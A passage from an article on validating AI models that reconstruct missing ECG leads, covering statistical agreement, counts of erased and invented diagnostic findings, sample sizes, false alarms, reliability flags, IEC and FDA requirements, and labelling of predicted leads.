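The limits of agreement are uncertain by about ±3.35 · SD/√n for n patients. If the ST errors have an SD of 0.02 mV, the limits are ±0.039 mV. With 100 patients, the true limits could be as wide as ±0.046 mV, which still passes, but with 30 patients they could be as wide as ±0.051 mV, which fails.

The errors must stay within the limits for each diagnosis and patient group, because an overall average can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose 5% of the test patients are having an anterior heart attack, and the model underestimates their ST elevation in V2 by 0.13 mV. If it is correct on average for everyone else, the overall bias is only −0.0065 mV. Researchers should report results at least by sex, age, body size, the target disease and the conditions that imitate it.

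The labels that define these groups need checking too. In the Chinese recordings that Lomoio and colleagues used, one code covers both left bundle branch block and a block in only one of that bundle's branches. The two conditions affect the QRS complex differently, so a result for that code alone would be hard to interpret.

### Count erased and invented findings

A small reconstruction error matters if it moves a patient across a diagnostic threshold, while a much larger one may not affect the diagnosis. The direct test is to apply the diagnostic criterion to each patient's recorded and reconstructed ECGs, then count how many patients meet it on both, on neither, only on the recorded ECG, or only on the reconstructed one. In this invented example, 1,000 people have chest pain, and the criterion is ST elevation in both V2 and V3 that reaches the threshold for the patient's age and sex.

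| | Reconstruction meets the criterion | Reconstruction does not |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ECG meets the criterion | 70 | 30 (erased) |
| Recorded ECG does not | 18 (invented) | 882 |

The model erased ST elevation in 30 of the 100 patients who had it (30%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 40%) and falsely added it in 18 of the 900 who did not (2%, 1.3% to 3.1%). Of the 88 reconstructions that show ST elevation, about one in five is therefore wrong. If the developers had set limits of 5% for erased findings and 1% for falsely added ones, the model would fail on both, because both confidence intervals lie entirely above the limits.

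Summary figures would make the model look much better. The two ECGs agree in 95.2% of patients. Cohen's kappa, which corrects this agreement for chance, is 0.72, a value that researchers often call substantial. Comparing the total number of patients with ST elevation on each kind of ECG is even less informative. If the model had falsely shown ST elevation in 30 patients instead of 18, both totals would be 100, although 60 patients would have the wrong result.

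Some patients are so close to the threshold that even two recorded ECGs would give different results. Researchers can measure how often this happens by applying the criterion to two separate stretches of each recorded ECG. If only 4 of the 100 findings disappear from one stretch to the next, most of the 30 erased findings come from the reconstruction. Listing how large each erased finding was also helps, because a model that turns 2.1 mm into 1.9 mm has a smaller defect than one that turns 4 mm into 1.7 mm, though each adds one patient to the same cell.

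In the emergency department study *Agreement between actual and synthesized right-sided and posterior electrocardiographic leads*, researchers used the standard 12 leads to synthesize extra ones for the right side and back of the chest. They then assessed whether the synthesized and actual leads agreed on ST elevation, ST depression and inverted T waves. Studies of AI reconstruction could tabulate agreement in the same way for every criterion in the intended use, including Q waves and the voltage rules for hypertrophy.

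### How many patients with the disease

If a model misses none of n findings, the true miss rate could still be as high as p, where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To exclude a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a study needs 59 patients with the disease and no misses. If the model misses one patient, the study needs 93, and if it misses two, 124. Excluding a miss rate of 2% takes 149 patients with no misses, and excluding 1% takes 299.

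Fifty-nine patients with the disease is a minimum, and a good model would often fail a study of that size. A model with a true miss rate of 2%, well below the limit, would get through 59 such patients without a miss only 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹). The minimum applies to each group separately, so claims about both men and women need 59 cases in each. If 5% of people with chest pain have the disease, finding 59 cases means enrolling about 1,180 patients with chest pain.

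This calculation suits findings that are clear on the recorded ECG, where a perfect score is a realistic aim. Doctors' readings of reconstructed ECGs should instead be compared with their readings of recorded ones, because the cardiologists in Mason and colleagues' study missed 31% of STEMIs even on the recorded ECGs.

### Paired readings and an independent outcome

The same doctors should read three versions of each patient's ECG: the recorded 12-lead ECG, the reconstruction, and a version with only the measured leads and any limb leads that can be calculated exactly from them. They should read the versions in random order, with several weeks between versions of the same ECG. If they do no better with the reconstruction than with the third version, the predicted leads add risk without any benefit.

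The reference diagnosis should come from a test other than the ECG. For a blocked artery, that test is angiography. But doctors are more likely to send a patient for angiography if the recorded ECG shows ST elevation, so a study limited to those patients would favour the recorded ECG over the reconstructed one. Patients who don't have angiography need repeated blood tests for heart damage and follow-up. For hypertrophy, the reference can be an ultrasound or MRI scan of the heart. Rhythm disorders are an exception because the ECG itself defines them, so the best available reference is a longer standard recording.

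Paired readings also make better use of the patients. Suppose 200 people have a blocked artery, and doctors recognise 140 of them on the recorded ECGs and 130 on the reconstructions. They recognise 16 only on the recorded ECG and 6 only on the reconstruction. Sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points, and the standard error is:

√(16 + 6 − (16 − 6)²/200) / 200 = 0.023

The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.5 to 9.5 points. If the two sets of readings had come from different groups of 200 patients, the interval would run from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 14. A study with several readers also has to allow for differences between readers, which usually widens the interval.

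This result would meet a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. Choosing the margin is a clinical decision, because each point of sensitivity lost means one more missed case among every 100 people with a blocked artery. Sensitivity and specificity should each have a margin, because a single margin for accuracy can hide a large loss of sensitivity, as it did in Mason and colleagues' study. Readings of "unable to determine" should stay in the analysis as a separate result.

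### A prospective test on the device

The earlier steps can all use stored recordings, but a prospective test enrols new patients one after another, with the model fixed before the first one arrives. Patients or staff put on the device as they would in normal use, and it records at the same time as a hospital machine takes a standard ECG. The results include every attempt. If the recordings from 10 of 100 patients are too noisy to use and the result is right in 81 of the other 90, the device gave a correct result for 81% of patients, not 90%.

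Researchers can also use the simultaneous standard ECG to find where errors come from. If the device records standard leads, they can run the model first on the device's recording of those leads and then on the hospital machine's. Errors that appear only with the device's recording come from its electrodes, filters or noise. The remaining errors come from the model, or from the part of each missing lead that the measured leads do not determine.

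Test conditions should match the claimed use. Under the American heart societies' 2007 recommendations, an ECG recorded sitting up does not count as equivalent to one recorded lying down, so a device intended for seated use should be tested on seated patients. If the manufacturer allows six months between calibrations, patient-specific coefficients should be tested six months after calibration, not on the day of calibration. Unsupervised home use requires a further study of how often people obtain a usable recording.

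### False alarms when the disease is rare

The table shows what would happen among 10,000 people if a system detected 90% of heart attacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of people who were not having one.

| Share having a heart attack | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
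| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Many test sets resemble the top row because researchers add extra patients with the disease. Home users are closer to the bottom row. At 1% prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.9% for more than half the alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low, a study would need about 330 people without the disease, even if none of them had a false alarm.

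Repeated use adds to the problem. If false alarms were independent from day to day, a healthy person who recorded one ECG a day would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. But false alarms probably cluster in people whose anatomy the model handles badly, who would get them repeatedly.

In *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation*, Young and Schmid (2021), who help draft the international standard for ECG equipment, accept test sets with extra diseased patients if the manufacturer adds supporting analysis. They also ask manufacturers to consider how common each diagnosis is. A table like the one above, with the prevalence expected in actual use, would be a simple way to do that.

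### Flagging unreliable recordings

Even a model that passes every test will be wrong for some patients. A system with a reliability flag would withhold doubtful results and prompt for a standard ECG. Few published studies have tested such flags on reconstructed leads.

**Spread across samples or models.** Developers can draw 50 versions of V3 from a diffusion model using the same input, or train five networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Draws from a well-trained diffusion model vary as much as V3 does among patients with the same measured leads. Networks trained on squared error instead all estimate the average V3 for those patients, so their outputs can be nearly identical and still be far from the true value.

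*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I with Metadata Integration* provides the most direct test of whether the spread in a model's outputs tracks its reconstruction error. The study used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network (here a fifth of the units in certain layers) on each run. It ran the network 1,000 times on each of 1,588 test ECGs and calculated the standard deviation of the outputs at every instant. The correlation between this spread and the relative error ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 across leads and was highest in V6. Both the spread and the error were large in steep parts of the trace, such as the R wave, and in abnormal beats.

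The researchers acknowledge that the spread is not calibrated well enough for clinical use. They also divided each ECG's spread by its maximum, so the highest value is always 1, however good or bad the reconstruction is. The result can suggest which waves in an ECG are doubtful, but it is weak evidence about which patients need another recording. Dropout can miss the same uncertainty that separately trained networks miss, because it varies the network and not the patient. All the ECGs came from one Chinese dataset, and the study did not test whether the flag would catch a diagnosis erased by the reconstruction.

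A **calibrated prediction interval** shows the doctor how far off a reconstructed measurement might be. One simple method, conformal prediction, uses data from patients who were not in the training set. With 99 such patients, the developer calculates the size of each patient's error in the ST level of V3 and finds the 90th smallest, say 0.08 mV. For a new patient from the same population, the predicted ST level plus or minus 0.08 mV contains the true level at least 90% of the time. If the prediction is 0.15 mV, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.23 mV. For a 45-year-old man, this interval includes the 0.20 mV threshold for ST elevation, so the device should report the result as inconclusive.

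The 90% is an average over all patients, though. If 5% of them are having a heart attack, the intervals could miss the true level in all of those patients and still reach 90% overall. Developers therefore have to check the intervals within each diagnosis and recalibrate them for each new device or population. There seems to be no published test of such intervals on reconstructed leads.

A program can hide one measured lead, predict it from the others and compare the prediction with the recording. It can also check that the predicted limb leads obey the identities that relate them, such as I + III = II. A large discrepancy may mean that an electrode is loose or swapped, or that the patient is unlike those in the training data.

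None of these checks can detect an error in the part of a missing lead that the measured leads do not determine, because two patients with identical measured leads get the same result even if their missing leads differ. A reconstruction can therefore pass every check and still have the wrong V3. Prediction intervals and random draws cannot distinguish such patients either, but if their spread is wide enough, they can show the doctor that the predicted lead is uncertain for both.

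The table of erased and invented findings can also be used to test a flag. Suppose a flag rejects 150 of the 1,000 reconstructions in the hypothetical example. Rejecting 150 at random would catch four or five of the 30 erased findings. If the flag catches 20, it is useful, but the other 10 still reach the doctor without a warning. The 150 patients whose reconstructions are rejected also need a standard ECG, which may be unavailable in the remote places where reconstruction would help most.

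### What the IEC standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main performance standard for ECG machines, IEC 60601-2-25. It covers machines that produce ECG reports for diagnosis (IEC, 2011). Young and Schmid explain that its tests of interpretation software cover only the accuracy of wave heights and intervals, using simulated signals and a small set of real ECGs measured by human readers.

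A machine can pass a test of how accurately it measures incoming signals and still predict a lead that does not match the patient's real one. Simulated signals are a particularly poor test of reconstruction because the relations between their leads may not resemble those in a human body.

A successor, IEC 80601-2-86, will combine the separate standards for diagnostic machines, monitors and portable recorders. IEC (2026) registered it as a draft international standard on 20 May 2026 and lists it as the revision of the 2011 edition. The draft's published scope includes watches and patches that record an ECG to diagnose, treat or monitor a patient. According to BSI's page on the draft, *BS EN IEC 80601-2-86*, the draft also restores requirements the IEC dropped when it merged two older standards. According to Young and Schmid, these included reporting the accuracy of diagnostic statements and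 testing measurements in the presence of noise.

Young and Schmid count software that interprets a 12-lead ECG derived from a reduced lead set, such as EASI, as a diagnostic 12-lead algorithm. Under the draft standard they describe, its manufacturer would have to test and report the accuracy of its diagnoses. The draft sets no pass mark, but they stress that performance must still suit the intended use. They also concede that the available test databases have well-known limitations and that no better public ones were ready for the standard.

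The published scope does not mention predicted leads. It defines diagnostic equipment as equipment that acquires, displays or analyses a 12-lead ECG for diagnosis, which leaves open whether three measured and nine predicted leads count as a 12-lead ECG. Young and Schmid also do not describe a test for whether a reconstruction removes real findings or adds false ones.

### What the FDA asks for

FDA's *Diagnostic ECG Guidance* helps companies prepare 510(k) applications for ECG machines. It is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The agency has written separate guidance for AI devices in general, which covers testing a model and managing it after release. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm's summary, says that the FDA expects developers to describe their models openly, validate them in representative populations, address bias and monitor performance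 after sale. The final version of that guidance is on the FDA's B-list of lower-priority planned publications.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes to an AI model that a company plans in advance. For a reconstruction model, such a plan should at least require the company to recount erased and invented findings after every retraining, because new training data can change which findings the model erases even if the average error stays the same.

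General guidance of this kind sets no limit on ST error in a predicted lead. The FDA has so far handled that question product by product, restricting what doctors may use the leads for. Innolitics' *HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System* reproduces HeartBeam's clearance, which describes the synthesized ECG as "similar, but not identical" to a standard one.

### How to label predicted leads

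Cardiology societies have been clearest about labelling. In their 2007 recommendations, the American heart societies ask for a clear label on synthesized ECGs and on any ECG recorded with the limb electrodes on the torso. They accept that EASI may be adequate for purposes such as rhythm monitoring, but they set no limit on the error in a synthesized lead and do not specify the label's wording.

A label also protects against false comparisons over time. *Standardization of reduced and optimal lead sets for continuous electrocardiogram monitoring* warns against comparing ECGs from different reduced lead sets with one another, or with a standard ECG, to judge whether a patient's condition has changed. It mentions reported misdiagnoses from such comparisons. Similarly, a doctor who compares Monday's reconstructed V3 with Tuesday's recorded V3 might see a new ST elevation when only the method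 has changed.

A single line at the top of the page would satisfy the 2007 wording, but it would not show a doctor that V2 is measured and V3 is predicted. A better design would put a label beside each predicted trace and draw the trace in a different line style, though no society requires this. The label should also be stored in the file. Otherwise, hospital software could automatically compare a predicted lead with an earlier recorded one, and the doctor would see only the resulting alert.
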